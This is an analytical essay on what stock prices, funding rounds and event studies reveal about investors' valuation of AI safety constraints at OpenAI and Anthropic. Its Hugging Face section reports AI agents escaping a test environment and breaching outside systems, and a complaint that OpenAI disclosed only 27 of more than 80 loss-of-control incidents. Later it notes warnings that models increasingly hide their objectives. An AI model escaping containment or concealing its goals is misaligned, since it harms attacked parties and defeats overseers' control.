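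The planned sale of employees' shares, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, gave the closest thing to a market price for OpenAI. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they expected either no sale or a lower price. By Saturday night the sale looked likely to go ahead again, because staff were trying to bring Altman back. On Monday, Jones called it "effectively dead on arrival". After Altman returned, Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale would proceed at a valuation of $86 billion.

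The crisis could have reduced OpenAI's value without changing the sale price. The parties had agreed on a valuation of $86 billion beforehand, and the buyers only had to decide whether to go ahead. Suppose they would have accepted a valuation of up to $100 billion before the crisis and up to $90 billion after it. The sale would still have gone through at $86 billion, and the price would not have reflected the 10% drop.

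### OpenAI's restructuring

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed its conversion into a more conventional for-profit company. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal lifted restrictions on raising capital but left the nonprofit in control, and that California's attorney general said he had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety. The deal may therefore have tightened the safety constraints on OpenAI.

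Microsoft's shares rose 4% early in the day after its deal with OpenAI and were up 2.4% at 11 a.m., according to *Microsoft stock rises 4% after OpenAI deal*. They closed up nearly 2% at $542.07, according to TMTPost's *Microsoft Market Value Tops $4 Trillion after OpenAI Deal*. For a company worth $4 trillion, that is a gain of almost $80 billion in market value.

Microsoft received 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion. For the stake alone to explain Microsoft's $80 billion gain, OpenAI's value would have had to rise by nearly $300 billion in a day. The agreement also gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. Investors were reacting to all these terms at once.

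Investors were also buying other technology shares. Bloomberg's *Stocks Get Tech Lift in Run-Up to AI Earnings Test* (2025) reported that the largest technology companies rose that day while most shares in the S&P 500 did not. Microsoft's results were due the next day. The talks had lasted nearly a year, so the share price presumably already reflected some of the deal's value.

The terms of SoftBank's investment in OpenAI give more direct evidence of what one investor wanted. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion. The second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI restructured by about the end of the year, but only $10 billion if it didn't (SoftBank Group, *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2025). SoftBank completed its own $22.5 billion share of that payment on 26 December (SoftBank Group, *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion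 Investment in OpenAI*, 2025).

Up to $20 billion of investment therefore depended on the restructuring. That figure doesn't measure what the old structure cost OpenAI's owners, because an investor who puts in $20 billion gets shares in return, and the valuation before the investment was $260 billion in either case. The condition also concerned how OpenAI divided its profits, not whether the nonprofit could dismiss the chief executive. It shows that SoftBank cared a lot about its financial rights, but it is little evidence of how SoftBank valued safety oversight.

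### Two decisions at Anthropic in one week

Anthropic loosened one constraint and kept another within four days in February 2026. On Tuesday 24 February it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had first adopted in 2023. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Semafor reported that the new version replaced this pledge with more flexible responses. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

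Anthropic had no listed shares at the time. If Amazon was worth $2.5 trillion and owned 15% of Anthropic, which was valued at $380 billion, a 5% change in Anthropic's value would have moved Amazon's shares by about 0.1%.

The true effect was probably much smaller than 5%. If investors had seen a 5% chance that the old policy would force a six-month delay costing 4.7% of Anthropic's value, removing the pledge would have added about 0.2%, or $0.9 billion. If they had always expected Anthropic to drop the pledge before it became expensive, the gain would have been close to zero. They might even have taken the change as a sign that models were approaching a level at which the old policy would have required a pause.

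The other decision was Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two limits, no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026). On Friday 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk.

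*Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026) is timestamped 4:20 p.m., and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) is timestamped 5:31 p.m. New York time. If the designation came after the close, investors in listed companies could not react to it in regular trading until Monday 2 March. By then the United States was at war with Iran, which affected oil prices, defence companies and the whole market. The Pentagon's formal notice on Thursday 5 March provides a second event date, but *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) described the notice as carrying out an earlier threat, so investors could have anticipated it.

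Palantir's shares would be a poor proxy for the cost to Anthropic of being blacklisted. Palantir, which is listed, used Claude for its most sensitive military work, and Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* (2026) predicted that it would need a deal with one of Anthropic's competitors. Its shares would therefore reflect its own cost of switching suppliers. Palantir also sells software to armed forces, so the war could have raised its shares while the loss of Claude lowered them.

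Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, according to PoweredByAI's *The trap Anthropic built for itself* (2026). That is about 0.05% of $380 billion. Hegseth's statement that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do business with Anthropic was a larger threat, because Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, sell to the Pentagon. An estimate of the damage would therefore depend mainly on how far investors expected the government to go. It would measure the cost of the government's retaliation, and another administration might not have retaliated over the same two limits.

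### Anthropic's valuation before and after

Anthropic completed a $30 billion funding round on 12 February, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). On 28 May it raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Its decisions to weaken its pause commitment and to limit military use both fell between the two rounds, so the increase in valuation can't show whether investors liked one, both or neither.

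Revenue is a better explanation for most of the increase. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $14 billion at the time of the February round, according to CRN's *Anthropic Raises $65B As It Scales Partnerships*, and passed $47 billion in May, according to The Decoder's *Claude company Anthropic nears a trillion-dollar valuation* (2026). The ratio of valuation to revenue therefore fell from 27 to about 21. Neither the higher valuation nor the lower ratio shows whether investors approved of what Anthropic did in February, since investors usually pay a lower multiple as a company grows.

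The private market provides a price for Anthropic between the two rounds. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic* (2026) reported an implied valuation of about $1 trillion in April, with few shareholders willing to sell. But Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that any share transfer its board had not approved was void, so some buyers may have paid for shares they would never own.

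| Event | Date | Usable listed prices | Later funding terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restructuring | 28 October 2025 | Microsoft, up nearly 2%, with several other terms in the same deal | $122 billion at $852 billion, March 2026 |
| Anthropic's weaker pause commitment | 24 February 2026 | Amazon and Alphabet, both heavily diluted | $65 billion at $965 billion, May 2026 |
| Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk | 27 February and 5 March 2026 | Amazon, Alphabet and Palantir, all affected by the Iran war | The same round in May 2026 |

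The May round rules out the extreme claim that refusing the Pentagon would leave Anthropic unable to raise money, but the refusal may still have had a large cost. Without the dispute, investors might have valued the company at $1.1 trillion, in which case the refusal cost its shareholders 12%.

### Fines for misconduct

If investors reliably punished safety failures, managers would have a financial reason to prevent them. *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?* (Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat, 2023) tested whether investors punished companies after 31 fines of at least €450,000 under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. The fines, issued from 2020 to 2022, totalled €1.83 billion. The study used the market model and an event window from five trading days before each fine to five trading days after.

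Only three of the 31 cumulative abnormal returns were significant: −8.9% for Google, −10.8% for Equifax and −13.4% for Amazon. The researchers concluded that markets did not react to the misconduct and that companies could treat fines as an acceptable cost. The size of the fine made no significant difference to returns. Returns were higher for companies with more violations and lower when a subsidiary was fined.

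The study was very unlikely to detect a loss of ordinary size in any single case. Its t-statistics imply a typical standard error of about 6%, so it could reliably detect only losses of about 17% or more. Earlier research on corporate misconduct generally found losses of 1% to 2%. With 31 independent tests at the 5% level, there is also about a 20% chance of three or more significant results even if no fine had any effect.

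The 31 published returns average −2.1%, with a standard error of about 1.3% if the cases are independent, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −4.7% to +0.4%. The mean is not significantly different from zero, but it fits a typical penalty of 1% to 2% at least as well as it fits no penalty. The cases are not fully independent, since Carrefour, for example, appears twice on the same day with the same return.

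The individual results are even less reliable. Google's €5 million fine was trivial for a company of its size, and the event window fell during the stock market crash of March 2020. The study also appears to have swapped the dates of Amazon's two fines. Luxembourg's regulator imposed the €746 million fine in July 2021, but the study dates it to February 2022 and links it to the 13.4% loss.

Some of the fines were not about AI, and some may have been good news for investors. Britain's regulator proposed fining British Airways £183 million in 2019 for failing to protect customers' data from hackers, then reduced the fine to £20 million in 2020. Investors who had feared the original amount had no reason to sell when the regulator announced the reduced fine.

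### Tail risk and the release of ChatGPT

In *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Sustainable Finance Alliance, 2026), Ceccarelli and Wang tested whether ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 made investors worry more about tail risk (a small chance of a very large loss) at companies that use AI. They used environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings from before the release to measure how well companies managed this risk. Companies with better ratings later suffered fewer cyberattacks and data breaches, which supports this measure.

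The event window ran from one trading day before the release to ten days after. American companies in the lowest-rated fifth had an average abnormal return of −2.9%, compared with +1.0% for those in the highest-rated fifth. After controls for size, industry and other traits, the lowest-rated fifth did 2.3 percentage points worse than the middle fifth. Differences among the better-rated groups were not significant. The underperformance was concentrated among companies with high exposure to AI, and ratings for privacy and data security mattered most.

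Option prices moved in the same direction. Protection against a large fall became relatively more expensive for companies with poor ratings, but analysts did not lower their profit forecasts for those companies. Ceccarelli and Wang infer that investors demanded a higher return for bearing tail risk, not that they expected lower profits. Alternatively, analysts may not yet have decided that ChatGPT mattered to companies outside the technology industry.

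Every company in the study shares one event date, and the event window contained plenty of other news. On the day of the release, the chair of the Federal Reserve signalled slower interest-rate rises, and the S&P 500 gained about 3%. The window closed on the day of the Federal Reserve's next interest-rate decision. Ceccarelli and Wang used the method of Cohn and colleagues to account for shares moving together, and their result held. That makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out the effect of the interest-rate news.

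Returns over the next two years are hard to reconcile with a risk premium. Among companies highly exposed to AI, those with poor ratings beat those with good ratings by 0.08% to 0.09% a day in 2023 and 2024, or about 20% a year. If investors had demanded an extra 20% a year for just two years to hold the poorly rated companies, their shares should first have fallen by about 30%, but the estimated penalty for these companies was 4.8%. Most of the later gain must have come from something else, such as good luck or a recovery in shares that investors had wrongly sold.

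Ceccarelli and Wang repeated the test on Altman's dismissal, which they treated as news about AI safety. Over three days, companies in the lowest-rated fifth underperformed the middle group by 0.81 percentage points (t = −1.83). The effect of ratings was again stronger for companies with high AI exposure. But if those days were Thursday, Friday and Monday, almost two-thirds of the trading time came before the announcement, and by Monday investors also knew that Altman was going to Microsoft.

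The paper excludes technology companies, so it can't show whether investors punish developers for unsafe models. It offers some evidence that investors care how companies that use AI manage data and privacy. A developer could benefit from that concern if customers choose safer models, but the paper does not test this.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The breach later led OpenAI to pause some training. News of the incident came out in stages.

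| Date in 2026 | What the public learned |
|---|---|
| 16 July | An unidentified AI agent had attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models were responsible |
| 29 July | The agents had also breached a customer of a second technology company |
| 26 August | OpenAI's models had compromised parts of its own research systems |
| September | California was investigating OpenAI |
| 16 November | California sued |

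SoftBank's shares fell steeply on 17 July, the day after the first disclosure of the break-in. OpenAI did not confirm its role until 21 July, so the fall is hard to attribute to the break-in. The chip index fell on 24 July, three days after the confirmation, but reporters linked that fall to AI spending and memory prices.

No event study of the break-in appears to exist. Microsoft's share price would probably be a poor measure of investors' reaction, because OpenAI makes up only a small part of Microsoft's value. SoftBank's is more sensitive to news about OpenAI. After a report in April 2026 that OpenAI had missed its targets for users and sales, SoftBank fell 11.9%, the cloud companies CoreWeave and Oracle 7.1% and 6.5%, and Microsoft 1%, according to Inshorts' *Multiple tech firms see selloff as OpenAI misses its own goals*. A safety incident that investors considered equally damaging should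 have moved SoftBank's shares visibly, if the news came out on a single day.

California's suit has a clearer date, but *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) was published at 3:59 p.m. in New York, one minute before the market closed. Unless earlier reports turn up, the first full session after the news was on Tuesday 17 November. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the state had already subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, so some investors must have expected a suit.

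The possible cost is extremely uncertain. California is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation. The penalties would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents, but $50 billion if it counted one violation for each of 10 million users. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates, which could matter more than the penalties.

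### When danger and regulation arrive together

California's complaint alleged that OpenAI had admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27. The same complaint asked a court to restrict what OpenAI could do. An investor who sold in response could therefore have been worried about the technology, the company's honesty or regulation.

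Algebra can't separate the two without more information. If D is the effect of learning about the danger, the earlier formula becomes

price change = D + (p′ − p) × (L − N),

where p and p′ are the chances of a new law before and after the incident, and L and N are the company's values with and without the law. Suppose a developer's shares fall 2% after an incident that raises the chance of a law by 20 percentage points. If the law would cost shareholders 5%, regulation explains half of the fall. If it would cost them 10%, regulation explains all of it.

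An incident can also change whether a law is good for shareholders. Suppose the law would lower the value of a $100 share to $99. An accident then convinces investors that more accidents are likely and that the law would prevent some of them. They now value the share at $98 with the law and $96 without it.

| | Value with the law | Value without the law | Chance of the law | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
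| Before the accident | $99 | $100 | 20% | $99.80 |
| After the accident | $98 | $96 | 60% | $97.20 |
| After the accident, if the chance had not changed | $98 | $96 | 20% | $96.40 |

The price falls by $2.60 just as a law becomes much more likely, even though the higher chance of a law, on its own, adds 80 cents. A newspaper might reasonably, but wrongly, report that fear of regulation hurt the shares.

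Comparing companies only partly shows why investors react to a safety incident. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singled out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. If investors agreed, an incident at OpenAI should lower the value of its rivals too. But the prospect of a law binding every developer could do the same, so a fall in rivals' shares would not show whether investors feared similar incidents or new regulation.

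## What the prices imply about incentives to weaken oversight

A share price shows what a constraint is worth to a developer's shareholders, which helps predict whether managers will resist the constraint. The price doesn't show whether the constraint is a good idea, because most of the people a dangerous model could harm own no shares in the company that built it.

### Why a worthwhile constraint can lower the price

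Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and a safety constraint would cost it $20 billion but remove a 0.1% chance of an accident that does $50 trillion of harm. The expected harm avoided is $50 billion, so the constraint is worth two and a half times its cost.

The developer could not pay for $50 trillion of damage. After such an accident, the victims could take everything the company owns, but limited liability protects its shareholders' other property. Shareholders can therefore lose at most $1 trillion, and removing a 0.1% chance of that loss is worth only $1 billion to them.

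| Invented example | Developer's shareholders | Everyone else | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the constraint | −$20 billion | $0 | −$20 billion |
| Expected harm avoided | +$1 billion | +$49 billion | +$50 billion |
| Net effect | −$19 billion | +$49 billion | +$30 billion |

The share price falls by 1.9%, a loss of $19 billion, although society gains $30 billion. Investors have priced the shares correctly, and a perfect event study would report that loss. The shareholders would break even only if the company, which is worth $1 trillion, had to pay for $20 trillion of harm.

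Company disclosures have the same gap. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that Anthropic had written little about the risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. Anthropic's risk section is much longer than Meta's, which had 15,600 words when Meta went public, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. But securities law requires a company to disclose what could hurt its investors, so more disclosure of that kind wouldn't close the gap.

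Some shareholders have a reason to care about the wider harm. Suppose listed companies would bear half of the $50 trillion. An investor who owned the same small fraction of every listed company would then gain from the constraint, because it would save those companies $25 billion in expected losses and cost them $20 billion. The developer's share price would still fall by 1.9%. A pension fund might therefore vote for a constraint that lowers the value of its shares in the developer, if its vote could affect the outcome.

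### How a lower price becomes pressure

A fall in the share price weakens oversight only if someone who loses money has the power to weaken it. Managers and staff are the obvious candidates, because AI developers pay them partly in shares. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). At the offer price of $83, those shares are worth about $20 billion, so a 1.9% fall would cost each founder about $380 million. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which reduces the personal loss to about $76 million. But a founder who cares about the causes receiving the money may mind the rest of the loss almost as much.

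A lower share price also hurts a developer that needs capital, because it has to sell more shares to raise the same amount. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing and about $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power. If it raised $100 billion at $83 a share, it would issue about 1.2 billion shares. At a price 10% lower, it would have to issue another 134 million, or about 1% of the company, which is a real but tolerable cost. The pressure to weaken oversight would be much greater if investors refused to buy at any reasonable price, as some of OpenAI's staff feared during the board crisis of 2023.

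Shareholders would struggle to win a suit over a costly safety test, because American courts usually let directors decide what is good for the company. They have a better chance if they can show that the company misled them, for example by exaggerating its safeguards before an accident. This discourages false claims about safety, but it also discourages specific promises, because vague statements are harder to prove false.

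A buyer could profit by removing a constraint that the company had imposed on itself. If the constraint in the example lowered the developer's value to $981 billion, a buyer could pay $985 billion, drop the constraint and own a company worth $1 trillion. Buyers of listed companies usually have to pay far more than 0.4% above the market price, so such a takeover makes sense only if the constraint lowers the company's value by much more than 1.9%. A buyer also can't drop a constraint imposed by law.

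Employees can also exert pressure by threatening to leave. In 2023, OpenAI employees who threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft forced the board to back down without casting a shareholder vote, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that most of the directors who had removed him soon left. Large customers have similar power. Anthropic told investors that it gets much of its revenue from a few customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, and that losing even one could hurt it, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

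If the constraint comes from a law, the developer can lobby against it. A company that cares only about profit should spend up to the value at stake times the chance that its spending changes the result. If lobbying had a 10% chance of defeating the $19 billion constraint, the developer could justify spending $1.9 billion. The rest of the world has $49 billion at stake, but that is only about $6 a person, so hardly anyone has a reason to lobby for the law.

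Suppliers may have more reason than developers to oppose a slowdown. Nvidia's abnormal return after Amodei's September 2026 essay amounted to a loss of about $126 billion. The estimate is too noisy to rely on, but even a small part of that sum would pay for a lot of lobbying.

### When developers want the rule

Suppose instead that a licensing law would cost the invented developer $5 billion but would keep out rivals that would otherwise take $15 billion of its value. The developer would gain a net $10 billion, so it would have an incentive to lobby for the law even if the licence made nobody safer. Its share price would rise when the law passed, but the rise wouldn't show whether the public gained.

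A developer can also want rules for its competitors without wanting to shut them out. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses", as Ortutay reported. A careless company's accident also hurts its more careful competitors, so they may gain from a law that makes it take precautions.

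These motives are hard to tell apart in Anthropic's own proposals. In October 2026, somebody leaked a draft AI bill that the company had written. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, the bill it was based on. He doubted that it was better than no federal law, because it would have overridden so many state laws. A single national law would probably save Anthropic money, but a company that cared only about safety might also prefer it to a patchwork of state laws.

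A company that sincerely cares about safety may still support rules that serve its own interests. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* (2026) that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. Managers who are sure that the world is safer with their company in front will see little conflict between helping the company and helping everyone. They could sincerely support the same law that a cynical competitor would support for profit.

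### How markets could reward safety

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) are more hopeful about financial incentives in *AI Governance through Markets*. They argue that companies hold back from using AI partly because they can't judge its risks, so a developer that can demonstrate safety should sell more. They describe four ways this could happen: insurers can charge less to customers with safer systems, auditors can check developers' claims, large buyers can refuse to purchase models that fail their standards, and investors can examine the risks before putting money in.

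They express the value of an AI project to a company as

risk-adjusted value = E − λ × σ,

where E is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation of the return and λ measures how much the company dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a hospital expects to gain $10 million from an AI system, with a standard deviation of $4 million, and its λ is 0.5. The system is worth $8 million to the hospital. If an independent audit halves the uncertainty, the system is worth $9 million, and the hospital should be willing to pay up to $1 million more for the audited version.

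Insurance has changed behaviour in this way elsewhere. Tomei and colleagues describe how owners of commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas faced rising premiums. Some fitted new roofs to get better rates, which also reduced storm damage. The owners didn't need to care about anyone else's losses, because the insurer had put a price on the risk.

Disclosure is the main condition for this to work with AI. An insurer or customer can't reward the safer of two models without comparable information about both, so Tomei and colleagues call for standardised disclosures. They also acknowledge that AI is hard to insure. Nobody fully understands how the models work, and many businesses rely on the same few, so one fault could produce claims from all those businesses at once. They don't claim that market forces alone can protect society.

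This follows from their formula, in which E covers only the company's own returns unless the company deliberately includes harm to others. Suppose the value of the $1 trillion developer in the example has a standard deviation of $400 billion without the accident. A 0.1% chance of losing everything raises the standard deviation by only about $1 billion. With a λ of 0.5, the constraint is worth about $1.5 billion to the shareholders instead of $1 billion, still far below its $20 billion cost.

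Compulsory insurance could close the gap in theory, because an insurer liable for the whole $50 trillion would charge at least $50 billion to cover a 0.1% risk, but no insurer could pay that much. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Markets are therefore more likely to reward developers for preventing data leaks and faulty medical advice than for preventing the worst accidents.

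### Anthropic's protection from its shareholders

Anthropic designed its governance to resist some of this pressure. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

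This status lets directors give up profit for safety but doesn't specify how much. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the two. In a listed company, they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People injured by an AI model may have other legal claims, but they can't sue to enforce the company's mission.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a single share that lets it choose a majority of the company's board. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. They also have no authority over its strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the company or replace directors, but they couldn't stop the release themselves.

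The founders jointly control another special share, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and keeps that percentage even if Anthropic sells more stock. Ordinary investors share the other 49.9%, and Anthropic warned them that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any vote. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described the plan as a way to insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

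According to Lichtenberg, if most of the founders can't agree on how to cast the share's votes, they cast them in proportion to the ordinary shareholders' votes. This is a weak point because investors gain influence when the founders are divided, which could happen over an expensive safety decision. Their influence would be limited, though, because the trust would still choose most of the directors.

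The Class F share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so investors would need several years to replace the directors they elect. The trust's share has no expiry date.

| Source of pressure | Protection in Anthropic's structure |
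|---|---|
| Shareholder votes and hostile takeovers | Strong, at least while the founders' share lasts |
| Suits over the cost of safety measures | Fairly strong, because directors may weigh the public purpose |
| Suits over misleading statements | None |
| Pay in shares | Little, although the founders have pledged to give most of theirs away |
| The need for capital | None |
| Staff and customers who can leave | None |

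The structure lets the founders keep or weaken a safeguard even if ordinary shareholders object.

Investors might pay less for the shares because of this loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that public benefit status could lead some of them to do so. Before the prospectus appeared, the data company PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 and expected the final score to lie between 5.5 and 8.5, which left much more room to fall than to rise. Governance was the most uncertain item on PitchBook's scorecard.

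Past listings don't show whether such a discount is likely. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable companies by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class lagged by 2.4 points. The better returns could mean that investors had paid too little because they disliked the founders' control, or that founders of unusually good companies can insist on keeping control.

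### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay. Anthropic warned that its models might improve too quickly for adequate safety measures and that autonomous systems could cause harm without human intervention. According to Nolan, the company also said models were getting better at hiding their objectives, which could make it harder to measure whether they are safe.

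Anthropic also said that its dispute with the Pentagon over its limits on military use could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, but a divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case.

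These warnings are poor evidence of how large the risks are. A company has a legal reason to list anything that might go wrong, because investors have a weaker legal case over a danger that the prospectus described. The warnings also give no probabilities, so they don't help an investor weigh the risk that AI threatens humanity against the risk that a customer cancels a contract.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had still understated the danger. He complained that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The passages that Nolan and Ortutay quote support only part of this. Anthropic wrote plainly that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and a model that conceals its objectives is not an ordinary technical problem.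 Mowshowitz's complaint about sacrifices is stronger, because a general duty to balance profit against a public purpose doesn't commit the company to any particular sacrifice.

He also concluded that Anthropic won't slow down on its own. It will accept outside evaluators inside the company, but wants any wider slowdown to apply to the whole industry. That fits both its February 2026 decision to replace its pledge to pause and the invented example, since a developer that stops alone bears the whole cost and loses customers to rivals.

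As Mowshowitz reads it, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI models improve their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic does report that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. Constraining this work would therefore affect the part of the business on which Anthropic's future profits most depend. Many people who worry about losing control of AI would want to constrain this work first.

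Mowshowitz describes the trust as a body for good governance, not AI safety, which is largely right about its present members. Anthropic wrote that the trustees were to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields. The four in office are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security research institute, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government on national security. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. None of these people became known for work on AI safety, though they may be excellent at questioning managers.

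He claims that the founders will run Anthropic indefinitely, but their special share lapses when enough of them leave. He also wrote that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders' 50.1% doesn't let them choose the trust's directors, and Anthropic describes the employees' own share class as voting only on "certain limited matters". Any power to overrule the trust must therefore come from special provisions, not an ordinary shareholder vote.

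*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that, before the listing, the company's charter barred anyone from converting the trust's share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent. It presumes that the trust's own agreement allowed a large majority of shareholders to dissolve the trust, but that agreement is private. Investors can't accurately price the trust's independence without knowing how easily someone could end it.

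### Three meanings of a small reaction

Suppose a developer promises to delay any model that fails an outside safety test, and its shares show an abnormal return of −0.2%. The promise may be cheap. Investors may have expected it. Or they may not believe that the developer will keep it. A simple formula covers all three cases:

price change = −c × k × (1 − a),

where c is the cost to shareholders if the developer keeps the promise, k is the chance that it will, and a is the part of the effect already in the price.

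| Explanation | Cost if kept (c) | Chance of keeping it (k) | Already in the price (a) | Price change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.2% | 100% | 0% | −0.2% |
| Expected | 2% | 100% | 90% | −0.2% |
| Not believed | 2% | 10% | 0% | −0.2% |

Managers have very different incentives in the three cases. If keeping the promise costs the developer little, dropping it would gain shareholders almost nothing. If investors expected the promise before it was announced and believe the developer will keep it, dropping it would raise the share price by about 2%, ten times the fall on the day of the announcement. If investors don't believe the promise, managers feel little pressure to drop it until a model fails the test and the developer has to either break its promise or lose 2% of its value.

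Other dates can help a researcher tell the explanations apart. The table shows the price changes that each one implies.

| News | Cheap | Expected | Not believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reports that the promise was coming | No change | −1.8% | No change |
| A regulator starts to enforce the promise | No change | No change | −1.8% |
| The developer unexpectedly drops the promise | +0.2% | +2% | +0.2% |

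If a share's daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%, a 1.8% movement is too small to detect in a single day's return, but it would stand out in a half-hour return. To use that shorter window, the researcher would need news that was sudden, exactly timed and free of other information. A regulator's decision to enforce the promise might fail the last condition, for example, because it might also lead investors to expect further rules.

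The timing of a fall in the share price can also show that investors doubted a developer's promise to delay any model that fails a safety test. If a model fails on Monday and the developer announces the delay on Thursday, investors who trusted the promise will sell on Monday and the rest will wait until Thursday. A fall on Thursday is the clearer signal, because investors may also sell on Monday because they have learned that the model is dangerous.

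Evidence from outside the stock market may be more useful. Traders in a prediction market could bet on whether the developer will delay a model within a year of a failed test, and the market price would come close to measuring k directly. Engineers and accountants can estimate c from the cost of the tests and the likely length of a delay. Heavy lobbying against turning the promise into law would suggest that the promise is expensive and that managers don't feel bound by it.

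A safety commitment is particularly hard to price if investors don't know when it applies. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* criticises Anthropic for never making clear how it would decide to stop scaling up its models, and argues that fundraising and competition drive its decisions more than formal safety procedures do. If that is right, a flat share price after Anthropic made a safety commitment would be weak evidence that the commitment would cost the company little, because investors might expect the company to interpret it loosely.

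### Whether bonds reflect the risk of catastrophe

All of this assumes that investors think about catastrophe. They have little reason to bet on human extinction, since nobody would be left to collect a payout. But an investor who expects to die soon, or to be very rich soon, has less reason to save. If enough people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this idea to connect interest rates with beliefs about AI. A simplified version of the theory is

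real interest rate = i + x + γ × g − u.

Here i is people's impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is the expected growth of consumption. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer, and u reflects how much people save because the future is uncertain. If γ is 2, the interest rate rises by one percentage point when x rises by one point or when g rises by half a point. We therefore can't tell from a rise in interest rates whether investors expect AI to bring faster growth or extinction.

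Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared countries and found that real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. This supports the part of the theory about growth but doesn't directly test the part about extinction, which no country has experienced.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for changes in US government bond yields around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The releases ran from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They chose bonds because a government bond pays a fixed amount, whereas a share price mixes beliefs about the future with news about one company's profits.

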